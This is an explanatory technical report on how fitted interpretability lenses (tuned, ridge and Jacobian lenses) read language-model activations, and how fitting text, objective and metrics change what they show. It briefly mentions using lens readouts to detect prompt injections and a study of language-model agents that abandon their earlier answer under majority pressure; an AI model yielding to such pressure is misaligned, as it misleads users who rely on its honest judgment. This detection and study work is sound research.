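# How fitting data and fitting choices affect what interpretability lenses show

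## What is a fitted lens, and which choices go into fitting one?

A language model computes its next word in stages, and the intermediate stages produce long lists of numbers that people cannot read. In interpretability research, which studies what happens inside such models, a *lens* is a method that turns one of those lists into a ranking of words from the model's vocabulary. Researchers use lenses to follow the computation between the prompt and the answer. The oldest lens uses only parts of the model itself. Later lenses, called *fitted* lenses, contain a matrix that researchers estimate from a body of text. A word may rank near the top in a fitted lens because of the model, the text, or the way the researchers estimated the matrix.

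### What a lens works on

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector for every token position, usually several thousand numbers long. That vector is the *residual stream*. At the start it encodes little more than the token itself. The model then runs it through a stack of layers, often a few dozen, and every layer reads the vector, computes an update and adds the update on:

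$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is what that layer adds. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a second part, which transforms the information already at the current position. An *activation* is the value of the residual stream at one layer and one position, and a lens takes an activation as input.

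The model turns the vector into words only at the end. It normalises the last vector, which mostly means rescaling it to a standard size, and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row yields one score, or *logit*, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The final vector therefore needs no lens, but earlier ones do, because layer 12 may store "Mars" in a different form from the one that the unembedding matrix picks up.

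Comparing a lens with the model also takes a measure of how far apart two probability distributions lie. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. For a reference distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

summed over all tokens $v$. It equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. If a model gives "red" 90% and "blue" 10% while a lens gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. With the roles exchanged it is 0.74 bits, so the order matters, and a paper that reports a KL figure should state which distribution came first.

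### The logit lens, which has nothing to fit

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the *logit lens* in 2020. It applies the model's own last two steps to an earlier activation, as though the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

This is what the model would output if every later layer added zero. The formula uses no fitting data, so the choice of data can't affect the result, which makes the logit lens a useful reference point for the rest of this report. But it assumes that all layers store information along the same axes as the last one.

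The assumption works tolerably for GPT-2, the model on which nostalgebraist tried it, but badly for several others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the input token in more than half of the layers. They also averaged the probability the lens gives each token over a large body of text and compared the result with the model's own average. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence at most layers. By the same measure, the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differ by 0.0068 bits.

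They trace the problem to two sources. The later layers' contributions don't average to zero, so leaving those layers out removes a constant that the output stage relies on. Which directions vary together also changes from layer to layer, sometimes sharply just before the end. The first could be repaired by adding back a constant, and the second by realigning the directions with a matrix.

### Three ways to fit a map

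The *tuned lens*, which Belrose and colleagues proposed in the same paper, makes both repairs. For each layer it has a matrix $A_\ell$ and a constant vector $b_\ell$ (together an *affine map*), and it hands the result to the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Fitting means searching for the $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ that minimise the average KL divergence from the model's final distribution to the lens's distribution. The target is the model's own prediction, not the actual next word, so learning facts that the model lacks would not reduce the divergence. The search starts from the identity map, which is the logit lens, and runs stochastic gradient descent for 250 steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens in total. Where they could, the researchers took the text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining corpus,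 and they scored the lens on a separate slice. Newcomers follow the same routine in the project's tutorial, Tuned Lens' *Training and evaluating lenses*. They download the validation split of the Pile, a large public text collection, fit the lens with the default settings, and evaluate it on the test split.

A *ridge lens* leaves the vocabulary out of the fitting altogether. The researcher runs the model over some text, records each intermediate activation together with the final-layer vector, and fits a regularised linear regression from the first to the second:

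$$\min_{W,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|h_{\text{final}} - (W h_\ell + b)\|^2 + \lambda \|W\|^2$$

The answer comes out in one step, with no search:

$$W = \text{Cov}(h_{\text{final}}, h_\ell)\,\big(\text{Cov}(h_\ell) + \lambda I\big)^{-1}$$

The constant $b$ then makes the averages match. To read an activation, one applies $W$ and $b$ and continues with the normal output stage. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), which uses the same formula to map vectors from one model to another, notes that a small penalty $\lambda$ lets the matrix inverse amplify directions in which the source hardly varies, while a large one suppresses this amplification. The squared error counts every mismatch in the final vector according to its size, including mismatches that barely change any token's probability, whereas the tuned lens's loss counts only errors that show up in the probabilities.

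The *Jacobian lens*, from July 2026, starts from a different question. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how the final vectors would move if someone nudged the activation slightly. For a single text, a source position $t$ and a position $t'$ at or after it, the answer is a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the change in the $i$-th number of the final vector per unit of change in the $j$-th number of the activation. The lens averages these matrices over many texts and position pairs:

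$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{p,\,t,\,t' \ge t}\;\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Here $p$ runs over the texts. To read an activation, one multiplies it by this averaged matrix and continues with the model's own output stage:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

Replacing $J_\ell$ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Besides reducing noise, averaging the Jacobian over a thousand unrelated prompts is supposed to isolate the model's general disposition to voice a concept. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that disposition with how the concept is used in that prompt.

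To compute $J_\ell$, one runs the model forward over a text, then runs one backward pass for each dimension of the residual stream. Each backward pass fills in one row of the matrix for every layer. The published pseudocode sums over the later positions instead of averaging them, but for texts of equal length this only multiplies $J_\ell$ by a constant, which the normalisation removes. The procedure doesn't minimise anything, so the lens is "fitted" only in the sense that the matrix depends on which texts went into the average. A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation and drops the constant term that a first-order approximation would normally include.

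Regression and averaging derivatives are related ways to fit a lens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) treats the final-layer output, averaged over the present and later positions, as a function $f$ of the activation $h$. It compares the unpenalised regression slope, $\text{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$, with the average derivative, $\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)]$. Integration by parts moves the derivative from $f$ onto the probability density of $h$, and if that density is Gaussian, the two slopes are the same matrix, a result known as Stein's lemma.

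The average slope and the regression slope can differ when activations are not Gaussian. For example, if $f(h) = h^3$ and $h$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/3, both slopes are 1. If $h$ is uniform between −1 and 1, which has the same variance, the average slope is still 1 but the regression slope falls to 0.6, because there are no rare large values to make the line steeper. So a ridge lens and a Jacobian lens can differ even with unlimited text and no penalty. Gurnee and colleagues use the same lemma for a related lens and acknowledge that it holds only loosely, since real activations are not Gaussian and the output depends on more than the one activation. The second reason is more serious because a regression can pick up whatever accompanies an activation elsewhere in the text, while a derivative holds the rest of the text fixed.

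In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) fitted a Jacobian lens and a ridge lens on English text for the same model and found that the two could rank different tokens first for the same activation. Older lenses are also still in use. The same paper breaks ordinary logit-lens scores into smaller components and presents its ridge lens as a relative of the tuned lens. A survey from the same year, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes the logit, tuned and Jacobian lenses as working methods, each with its own limits.

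### One activation, read four ways

In an example with invented numbers, the residual stream has two dimensions and the vocabulary has three words, whose unembedding rows are (1, 0) for "Mars", (0, 1) for "red" and (−1, 1) for "general". The activation is (−1, 2). The later layers, on average, rotate vectors clockwise by a quarter turn. All three fitted lenses have learned this rotation, but the ridge penalty has halved its strength in the ridge lens. The tuned and ridge lenses have each also learned a constant. The example omits normalisation because rescaling a vector does not change the ranking.

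| Lens | Calculation | Vector to unembed | Mars | red | general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | none | (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | **3** |
| Tuned | rotate, add (0, 2) | (2, 3) | 2 | **3** | 1 |
| Ridge | rotate, halve, add (0, 0.2) | (1, 0.7) | **1** | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Jacobian | rotate | (2, 1) | **2** | 1 | −1 |

The logit lens skips the rotation and gives an irrelevant word. The other three lenses use the same rotation, but the tuned lens ranks "red" first, only because of its constant. A constant is the same for every activation, so it reflects what was common in the fitting text and doesn't depend on the prompt.

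Gurnee and colleagues compare three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's model, using a prompt that requires the intermediate step "Mars" to reach the answer "red". They number the layers from 0 to 100 regardless of how many the model has. The Jacobian lens gives "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens gives "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below layer 58 it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens ranks "red" first from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower in the list at some layers. This is an example of its tendency to show the final answer early. The comparison does not include a ridge lens.

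### What the researcher has to decide

The name of a lens settles less than one might expect. The table below gives the published defaults for the two best-documented recipes.

| Choice | Tuned lens, Belrose and colleagues | Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | match the final next-token distribution (KL) | none; average the derivatives |
| Fitting text | validation set of the pretraining corpus, where available | sample from a pretraining-like distribution |
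| Amount | 250 steps of 262,144 tokens | 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens |
| Target layer | final output; some fits keep the last layer inside the lens | penultimate layer on Sonnet 4.5 |
| Positions counted | each position's own prediction | each position's effect on itself and all later ones |
| Averaging | mean loss over tokens | mean over positions, then over prompts |
| Optimiser | gradient descent with Nesterov momentum | none |

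The amounts of fitting data differ by a factor of about 500, more because of the two procedures than because of any difference in care. Gradient descent needs many noisy adjustments, whereas each text in a Jacobian average contributes a complete matrix, which takes a lot of computation. He et al. needed about 11 hours on one A40 graphics processor to fit a Jacobian lens on 100 texts for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they estimate that the original 1,000 texts would take about 110 hours. Their main comparisons therefore use 100 texts per lens, taken from C4, a public collection of web pages. Their lens and the one on Sonnet 4.5 are both Jacobian lenses, but they differ in the model, the fitting text, and the amount of it.

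The target layer is an easily overlooked choice. The formula for the Jacobian lens uses the final layer, but the default on Sonnet 4.5 is the second-to-last layer, because Gurnee and colleagues saw that including the final layer sometimes added noisy tokens. Someone who implements the formula as printed gets a different matrix from the one behind most of the paper's results.

One can fit a lens using only an activation's effect on its own position, or only its effect on later positions. One can also hold the attention pattern fixed during the backward pass, so that the derivative covers what information moves between positions but not changes in which positions the model attends to. Because a few extreme Jacobians can dominate a mean, one can instead take the median, or discard texts or positions with unusually large values.

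Fitting a ridge lens requires choosing a value for $\lambda$ and a target. The target can be the final vector at the same position or, as in the analysis by Yan and colleagues, an average over the present and later positions. Neither the ridge lens nor the Jacobian lens uses an optimiser, so a random seed affects them only through the selection of texts. Training for the tuned lens always starts from the identity map, so the seed affects only the choice and order of texts.

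### From a readout to a conclusion

A *readout* is the ranked list of tokens, or the probabilities, that a lens gives for one activation. Most people use readouts to draw conclusions about the model, and most of the conclusions in the literature are of four kinds.

Some claims based on lens readouts concern the depth at which a prediction forms. Belrose and colleagues study this by following the readouts from layer to layer, and they use the way the readouts change to detect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in a model's input. Other claims concern *hidden intermediates*, concepts such as "Mars" that the model must compute to answer but that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. A third kind concerns language. As He and colleagues note, Gurnee and colleagues obtained English tokens from a model processing a Chinese prompt and took them as evidence that the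 intermediate computation runs in English.

The fourth kind concerns where to intervene. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction in the residual stream for one token. A researcher can add to an activation along one of these directions, or swap the activation's components along two of them. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport. When they swapped the "Soccer" component for the "Rugby" one, the model said it had thought of rugby.

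Drawing a conclusion from a lens's readout requires a rule, often unstated, for what counts as finding an intermediate. This rule determines how much the conclusion can change when the lens is refitted. For example, if an intermediate falls from first place to fourth, it still counts as found under a rule that accepts any of the top ten tokens, but not under one that accepts only the top token.

He and colleagues give an example of what they call corpus conditionality, the dependence of a lens's output on the text used to fit it. They give the model Qwen3.5-9B a Chinese prompt that asks for the capital of the United Kingdom, then apply two Jacobian lenses to the same activation at layer 26. The lens fitted on English text gives "London", and the one fitted on Chinese text gives "伦敦", the Chinese name for London. Both outputs suggest that the model has arrived at the right city by layer 26,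 but they conflict on which language the model computes in, and at most one can be right about that.

Claims about depth also depend on the lens. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applies two lenses to Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. Both lenses support the conclusion that the model represents the spider before its final layer. But the layer where the spider first appears differs by at least five between the lenses, about a seventh of the model's depth, even though the model and prompt are the same.

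If ten refits on ten different texts all put "spider" first, the word is unlikely to come from the fitting text. But this stability doesn't show that the model uses "spider" to arrive at "eight". Barez and colleagues stress, for the logit and tuned lenses, that information a lens can decode from an activation need not play any part in what the model does next. Testing whether the model uses it requires an intervention like the soccer-and-rugby one, on the spider prompt itself.

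## How do researchers measure whether two lenses disagree?

Two lenses fitted on different text are never exactly equal, so researchers need to know how large the difference is and whether it matters. They have compared the fitted matrices, the readouts the matrices give for the same activations, and how well each lens does at tasks such as finding hidden intermediates. Two lenses can be nearly identical by one of these measures and very different by another.

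### Comparing the maps

A lens assigns every token $v$ a direction in the residual stream. For the Jacobian lens this is row $v$ of $W_U J_\ell$, and for the tuned lens it is row $v$ of $W_U A_\ell$. If $a_v$ and $b_v$ are the directions that two lenses assign to the same token, the *mean cosine* averages their alignment over the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{V}|}\sum_{v} \frac{a_v \cdot b_v}{\|a_v\|\,\|b_v\|}$$

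A value of 1 means that all the directions coincide. Random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions have cosines close to 0. Researchers can compute the measure without evaluation text, and it detects a refit that has rotated the whole lens.

Cosine similarity between lens directions ignores the constant in an affine map, so it can miss large differences between readouts. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues found cosines of about 0.9 between tuned and logit lens directions in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, where the two lenses almost never gave the same top token. Nearly all of the difference came from the tuned lens's constant, and removing it reduced the KL divergence between the readouts to almost zero. Between layers 38 and 58 on the paper's 100-point scale, the cosine between Jacobian and logit lens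 directions rose from near zero to about 0.7, but the top tokens still rarely matched. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, which is wide enough for the two lenses to rank different tokens first.

The average also gives every token the same weight, so a large change in the few hundred words that a study is about can have little effect on an average that includes a hundred thousand others. Cosines can also change without affecting the ranking. For example, adding the same vector to every token's direction changes the cosines but shifts all the scores for a given activation by the same amount.

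*Subspace overlap* compares the region of the residual stream to which each lens responds. One picks the $k$ most important directions of each lens, makes each set orthonormal, and stores the sets as the columns of two matrices $U$ and $\tilde{U}$. The overlap is

$$\frac{\|U^\top \tilde{U}\|_F^2}{k},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 for identical subspaces and averages $k/d$ for random ones in $d$ dimensions. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, used it to check a Jacobian-based lens on an image encoder, with 64 directions out of 384 and therefore a chance level of 0.167. A lens fitted on 10 images overlapped the one fitted on 100 images by 0.877.

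The measure suits their lens better than it suits a lens on a language model. They use the subspace only to compute distances between images, and rotating the directions inside it leaves those distances unchanged. In a language model, such a rotation can change which word the lens ranks first. The choice of $k$ also matters, because the token directions of a Jacobian lens usually span the whole residual stream, and any two lenses that span it overlap perfectly unless researchers keep only the first $k$ directions.

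Gurnee and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the activations a model really produces. Their J-space $\mathcal{F}$ contains every vector that one can write as a sparse nonnegative sum of at most $k$ lens directions, with $k$ around 25. Let $e_\mathcal{F}(x)$ be the distance from an activation $x$ to the nearest point of $\mathcal{F}$, in other words the error left over when one approximates $x$ with 25 lens directions. For two lenses with J-spaces $\mathcal{F}$ and $\mathcal{G}$, the distance between the spaces is

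$$\Delta = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_x\,\big|e_\mathcal{F}(x)-e_\mathcal{G}(x)\big|^2},$$

where the average runs over activations from real text. A one-sided version counts only the activations that $\mathcal{G}$ approximates worse than $\mathcal{F}$ does. One could use it to ask whether a lens fitted on mixed text covers everything that a lens fitted on English covers. Nobody can try every set of 25 tokens, so they suggest a greedy search that adds one direction at a time. Anyone who implements the measure also has to settle a detail: the printed formula projects onto the full span of the chosen directions, which permits negative coefficients, whereas the J-space itself does not.

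A small $\Delta$ is weak evidence that two lenses agree. Gurnee and colleagues find that the J-space part never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. If the same holds for an activation's squared length, its distance to any J-space is between 95% and 100% of its length. The distances to two J-spaces can then differ by at most about 5% of that length, even if the J-spaces are unrelated. The measure also ignores which word belongs to which direction. Suppose a second lens had the same directions as the first, but with the labels "London" and "伦敦" swapped. A real refit would not do exactly this, but in this case the J-space distance would be 0, the subspace overlap would be 1, and the mean cosine would hardly change, while every readout that used to put "London" first would now put "伦敦" first.

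### Comparing the readouts

To compare two lenses' readouts, researchers feed both lenses the same stored activations. The *symmetric KL divergence* is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, so the order of the lenses doesn't matter. For the "red" and "blue" distributions in the previous section, it is 0.53 + 0.74 = 1.27 bits. Some papers halve the sum, so a reported value is hard to interpret unless the paper states its convention.

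The symmetric KL divergence compares whole distributions, so it is sensitive to the lenses' confidence as well as to how they rank tokens. If one lens gives "red" 90% and another gives it 60%, they have the same top token but a sizeable divergence. If one lens gives "red" 51% and "blue" 49%, and the other gives the reverse, the divergence is only about 0.002 bits, even though the top tokens differ.

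The *top-token disagreement rate* is the share of activations for which the two lenses rank different tokens first. This measure is closest to how people use lenses, since they mostly read the first few words. He and colleagues computed it on 80 prompts, reading the final position at four layers of each of two models and keeping the activations fixed while they changed the lens. The rate counts a near-tie the same as a complete reversal. It also depends on what counts as the same token, because many vocabularies have separate entries for a word with and without a leading space or a capital letter. He and colleagues matched decoded strings on one model and token numbers on the other.

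The rate also doesn't distinguish a translation from an unrelated word. To do so, He and colleagues break the score of each top token into contributions from *features*. These are directions learned from the rows of the unembedding matrix, and several tokens can share one. They then check whether the same feature contributes most to both top tokens. It does for "London" and "伦敦" in their example, so the two lenses disagree about the token but agree about much of what contributes to its score. They also compare the complete lists of contributions by cosine similarity. Pairs of different concepts from the same family of tasks average below 0.10, which provides a floor for judging other values. However, the features come from a separate fitted model, and training that model with another seed can divide the same score differently.

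### Comparing what the lenses can do

Unlike the measures so far, *pass@k* compares a lens's output with a known right answer. It uses prompts for which the researcher knows the hidden intermediate in advance. Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of such prompts, all with single-token intermediates, and applied the lens at one chosen position in each prompt. An intermediate counts as recovered at $k$ if it appears among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer, and pass@k is the share of intermediates recovered.

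To avoid choosing one value of $k$, they plot pass@k against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If $K$ is the largest $k$ considered and $r$ is the best rank that an intermediate reaches at any layer, that intermediate contributes

$$1 - \frac{\log r}{\log K}$$

to the average, or 0 if $r$ exceeds $K$. With $K = 100$, first place earns 1, second place 0.85 and tenth place 0.5. The logarithm therefore makes a fall from first to tenth as costly as a fall from tenth to hundredth.

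Pass@k measures whether a lens ranks an expected concept near the top in at least one layer. It does not penalise the lens for the other words it ranks highly, and the score stays the same if the concept moves from layer 40 to layer 60.

An *ablation* tests whether the direction that a lens assigns to a concept matters to the model. The researcher runs the prompt once and stores the output distribution. On a second run, at a chosen layer and position, the researcher removes the activation's component along the lens direction $v$ for the intermediate,

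$$h' = h - \frac{v\cdot h}{\|v\|^2}\,v,$$

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. The ablation effect is the KL divergence between the two outputs. On multi-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues got roughly twice as large an effect with Jacobian lens directions as with logit or tuned lens directions. Their text places the ablation at the readout position, while the caption to their results gives all positions, which is a stronger intervention. Two lenses need the same choice before their effects can be compared.

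Ablating a direction may have a large effect simply because it damages the model, so researchers need to ablate an unrelated direction for comparison. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), removing the direction of a concept named in the prompt left between 61% and 72% of answers intact across three models, while removing an unrelated word's direction left all of them intact. A small effect can also be misleading. Looped transformers pass the residual stream through the same layers several times, and in these experiments a later pass could rebuild a single direction removed earlier. Removing ten directions at once showed a stronger dependence than removing one.

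A *lens swap* replaces one concept with another. Let $v_s$ be the lens direction of the concept that is present, say "Soccer", and $v_t$ that of its replacement, "Rugby". The researcher puts them side by side in a matrix $V = [v_s\;v_t]$ and finds how much of each the activation contains:

$$c = V^\dagger h, \qquad V^\dagger = (V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

$V^\dagger$ is the *pseudoinverse* of $V$, and the second formula holds whenever the two directions are not parallel. The researcher then exchanges the two numbers in $c$, an operation written $\sigma(c)$, and puts the result back:

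$$h' = h + V\,(\sigma(c) - c)$$

The swap leaves the part of the activation at right angles to both directions unchanged. Some experiments multiply the change by a strength $\alpha$, but Gurnee and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 when they compare lenses. The swap succeeds if the model's top output becomes the answer that the new concept implies.

The pseudoinverse matters because lens directions for related words overlap. In an invented example, the direction for "Soccer" is $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$, the direction for "Rugby" is $v_t = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, and the activation is $h = (3.6, 0.8, 5)$. This activation contains 3 units of $v_s$ and 1 unit of $v_t$, and the pseudoinverse recovers these coordinates as $c = (3, 1)$. Plain dot products give 3.6 for "Soccer" and 2.8 for "Rugby", which overstates "Rugby" because most of the 2.8 comes from the overlap between $v_s$ and $v_t$. Swapping the two coordinates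 changes the activation to $(2.8, 2.4, 5)$, which also swaps the dot products and leaves the third number unchanged. When two directions are almost parallel, the calculation becomes unstable, and small errors in the directions produce large errors in the coordinates.

Swap success is the most demanding of these measures because the direction has to carry the right concept in a form that later layers use. On two fact-lookup tasks in *MicroLens* (2026), swaps along Jacobian lens directions produced the new answer for 73% and 45% of pairs, compared with 2% and 16% for logit lens directions and at most 1% for random edits of the same size. Failed swaps are harder to interpret. On antonym and translation tasks, swaps worked no more than 7% of the time for either lens, but replacing the whole activation with the new word's activation worked 80–88% of the time. The information was in the activation,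 but not along the directions that either lens assigned to it. Further controls are needed to establish what a successful swap proves.

### Equal scores, different words

Two lenses can have the same pass@k for every $k$ yet never agree on the top-ranked word. In this invented example, both lenses read the same layer on four prompts. The number in brackets is the rank of the hidden intermediate.

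| Hidden intermediate | Lens A's top token | Lens B's top token |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | Mars (1) | planet (2) |
| spider | web (2) | spider (1) |
| France | France (1) | Paris (3) |
| nine | number (3) | nine (1) |

Each lens ranks the target word first on two prompts, second on one and third on one. Both lenses therefore score 50% on pass@1, 75% on pass@2 and 100% on pass@3, and with $K = 100$ both have a normalised area of 0.90. But their top-token disagreement rate is 100%. Pass@k counts successes without recording which prompts they came from, and for $k > 1$ it doesn't depend on which word came first.

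Disagreement between two lenses on individual prompts doesn't matter if the claim is that lenses recover hidden intermediates in general, because either lens would support it. But it does matter if someone reads "web" on one transcript and concludes that the model had not yet thought of the spider. Comparing the lenses prompt by prompt shows where they disagree. *MicroLens* does this for its swaps with McNemar's test, which uses only the items on which one method succeeds and the other fails.

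Some averages have been stable in practice. In *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026), a score built on a Jacobian lens kept rank correlations of 0.964 to 0.990 when the fitting corpus changed. Saini and colleagues found that using their 10-image lens, which had an overlap of 0.877, changed agreement with human ratings by less than 0.002. These results support using those scores, but they don't show that two lenses would give the same words for a particular activation.

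### The refit baseline

Two lenses fitted on different samples of the same kind of text will differ slightly. To judge whether a lens fitted on news differs from one fitted on computer code because of the kind of text, researchers need to know how much two news lenses differ from each other. That amount is the *refit baseline*. Researchers should fit the baseline lenses on texts that do not overlap, using the same procedure as in the main comparison. They should also use the same amount of text, since smaller samples would make the baseline too high.

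He and colleagues measured this baseline for Ministral-3-8B by fitting lenses on two separate sets of 100 texts in each language. Lenses fitted in the same language disagreed on the top token for 1–10% of prompts, depending on the layer, far below the rates between English- and Chinese-fitted lenses. For Qwen3.5-9B they fitted only one lens per language, so they have no such baseline for that model.

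The same reasoning applies to other measures. The lens that Saini and colleagues fitted to a single image had a median overlap of 0.72 with their standard lens, which is not low given that two fits of the same image by different methods overlapped by only 0.69. *Silent Dissent* (2026), a study of language-model agents that give in to a majority, used a refit to check an average lens score. The score for an agent's original premise was 0.48 before the discussion and 0.25 in agents that had given in with their earlier answer hidden. Refitting the lens on 100 WikiText sequences changed the scores at individual layers by 0.01 to 0.05, too little to explain the difference.

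In the following example all the numbers are invented. A researcher has 80 prompts and three lenses, two fitted on separate samples of news and one on code. Between a news lens and the code lens, the top token changes on 52 prompts, or 65%. Between the two news lenses it changes on 8, or 10%. The excess is 44 prompts, or 55 percentage points. Its uncertainty depends on how the two sets of changes overlap:

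| | Same token in both news lenses | Different tokens in the news lenses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| News and code lenses differ | 46 | 6 | 52 |
| News and code lenses agree | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Total | 72 | 8 | 80 |

To estimate the uncertainty, the researcher scores each prompt +1 if only the change of corpus altered the top token, −1 if only the refit did, and 0 otherwise. The average is (46 − 2)/80 = 0.55, or 55 points, the same excess as before. The researcher then uses the *bootstrap*, which recomputes the average on several thousand random samples, each made by drawing 80 prompts from the original 80 with repeats allowed. The middle 95% of these averages run from about 43 to 66 points. Drawing whole prompts keeps each prompt's two results together, which matters because in some prompts the top two tokens are so nearly tied that almost any refit would change which one ranks first.

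A quick check gives nearly the same interval. The values have a variance of 48/80 − 0.55² ≈ 0.30, so the standard error is √(0.30/80) ≈ 0.061, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give 43 to 67 points. If all 8 refit changes had fallen among the 52, the interval would have been about 44 to 66. If none had, it would have been about 40 to 70. Readers can't work out this overlap from the two totals alone, so a paper should also publish the results for each prompt.

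An interval this far above zero would mean that, on prompts like these, switching from news to code changes the top token much more often than resampling the news does. It would not show which lens describes the model better. If the counts had been 10 and 8, with 4 prompts in common, the excess would have been 2.5 points, with an interval from about −5 to +10. That would be compatible with no corpus effect or with one of up to 10 points, so the researcher would need more prompts before calling the lenses equivalent. With counts of 52 and 45, the lens would change its top token on more than half the prompts even when refitted on the same kind of text. It would be too unstable for the researcher to attribute the changes to the corpus, and would need more fitting text or a better recipe.

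The bootstrap treats each prompt as independent evidence. Twenty rewordings of one question aren't independent, so the researcher should draw them as a group, as He and colleagues do when they test their score decompositions. Drawing prompts also leaves the three lenses fixed. *DANGERLENS* (2026), which compares Jacobian lens readouts from pairs of aligned models, draws paired prompts 5,000 times and states that its intervals are conditional on the training runs it used. In the news-and-code example, the interval likewise reflects variation in the choice of prompts but not in which news articles were used to fit each lens. To cover both, the researcher needs to fit several lenses per corpus, including at least two on code, because code lenses may vary more from sample to sample than news lenses do.

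## Does the training objective change what a lens reports?

Researchers can test the effect of the training objective, the quantity that fitting optimises or averages, by comparing different lenses on the same activations. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, the Jacobian lens averages derivatives, and the logit lens needs no fitting. The three agree in a model's last few layers but often give different words in earlier layers. The tuned lens tends to give the final answer many layers before the other two, so the choice of lens can change the layer at which the model seems to have reached its answer.

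### Three lenses on the same Claude activations

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the three lenses on Claude models, starting with examples. On the Mars prompt from the first section, the Jacobian lens gives "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward. When the model reads the amino-acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, the Jacobian lens gives a coherent series of intermediate concepts, but the tuned lens gives the next letter of the sequence. On a mental-arithmetic prompt, the Jacobian and logit lenses both give "nine" and then "seven", and the Jacobian lens also gives "arithmetic" and "math" in the layers below. The tuned lens lists "nine" at some layers, but below the predicted output.

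Gurnee and colleagues picked these prompts to illustrate how the other two lenses fail, so the examples don't show how often that happens. To measure this, they compare pass@k areas on six prompt sets: multi-step factual questions (multihop), associations, multilingual prompts, arithmetic with an order of operations, poetry, and typos. The Jacobian lens scores highest on all six. Its lead over the logit lens is modest on multihop and association prompts and substantial on the other four. The tuned lens trails both, and it recovers almost nothing on association and poetry prompts.

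On those two sets, the lens reads the activation at a full stop or a line break, where the likely next token gives little information about the concept. Training a lens to predict the next token therefore doesn't raise the concept's rank there. The benchmark's design also puts the tuned lens at a disadvantage, because every intermediate must differ from the model's predicted output. A lens that always ranked that output first would score zero on pass@1. But this doesn't fully explain why the tuned lens does worse than the logit lens. In the standard recipe, training starts from the logit lens, so a lower score means that training has made the lens worse at showing intermediates.

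The order reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. Gurnee and colleagues measured each lens's agreement with the final distribution at every layer, and the tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth. The Jacobian lens was the worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. They consider this an advantage because they want the lens to show what the model is computing rather than what it will output. The relevant ranking depends on the use: next-token prediction matters for stopping a model early and using its provisional answer, and pass@k matters for finding unspoken intermediate steps.

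Interventions compare the lenses better, because their results depend on how the model uses the changed activation. But part of the Jacobian lens's roughly twofold advantage in the multihop ablations from the previous section probably comes from how the lens is built. Leaving normalisation aside, each Jacobian lens direction is the average gradient of one token's final score. A step along a gradient changes that score faster than an equally long step in any other direction, so large effects are less surprising for this lens than for the others.

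The swap results are harder to explain that way. At all three model sizes tested, swapping along Jacobian lens directions changed the answer substantially more often than swapping along the other lenses' directions. The Jacobian lens direction for "Mars" is the one that makes the model more likely to say "Mars". But if a researcher swaps the "Mars" direction for the "Neptune" direction while the model answers a question about the planet's colour, the swap succeeds only if the model says "blue". The fitting procedure does not involve the step from planet to colour, so success suggests that later layers use the direction as a representation of the planet.

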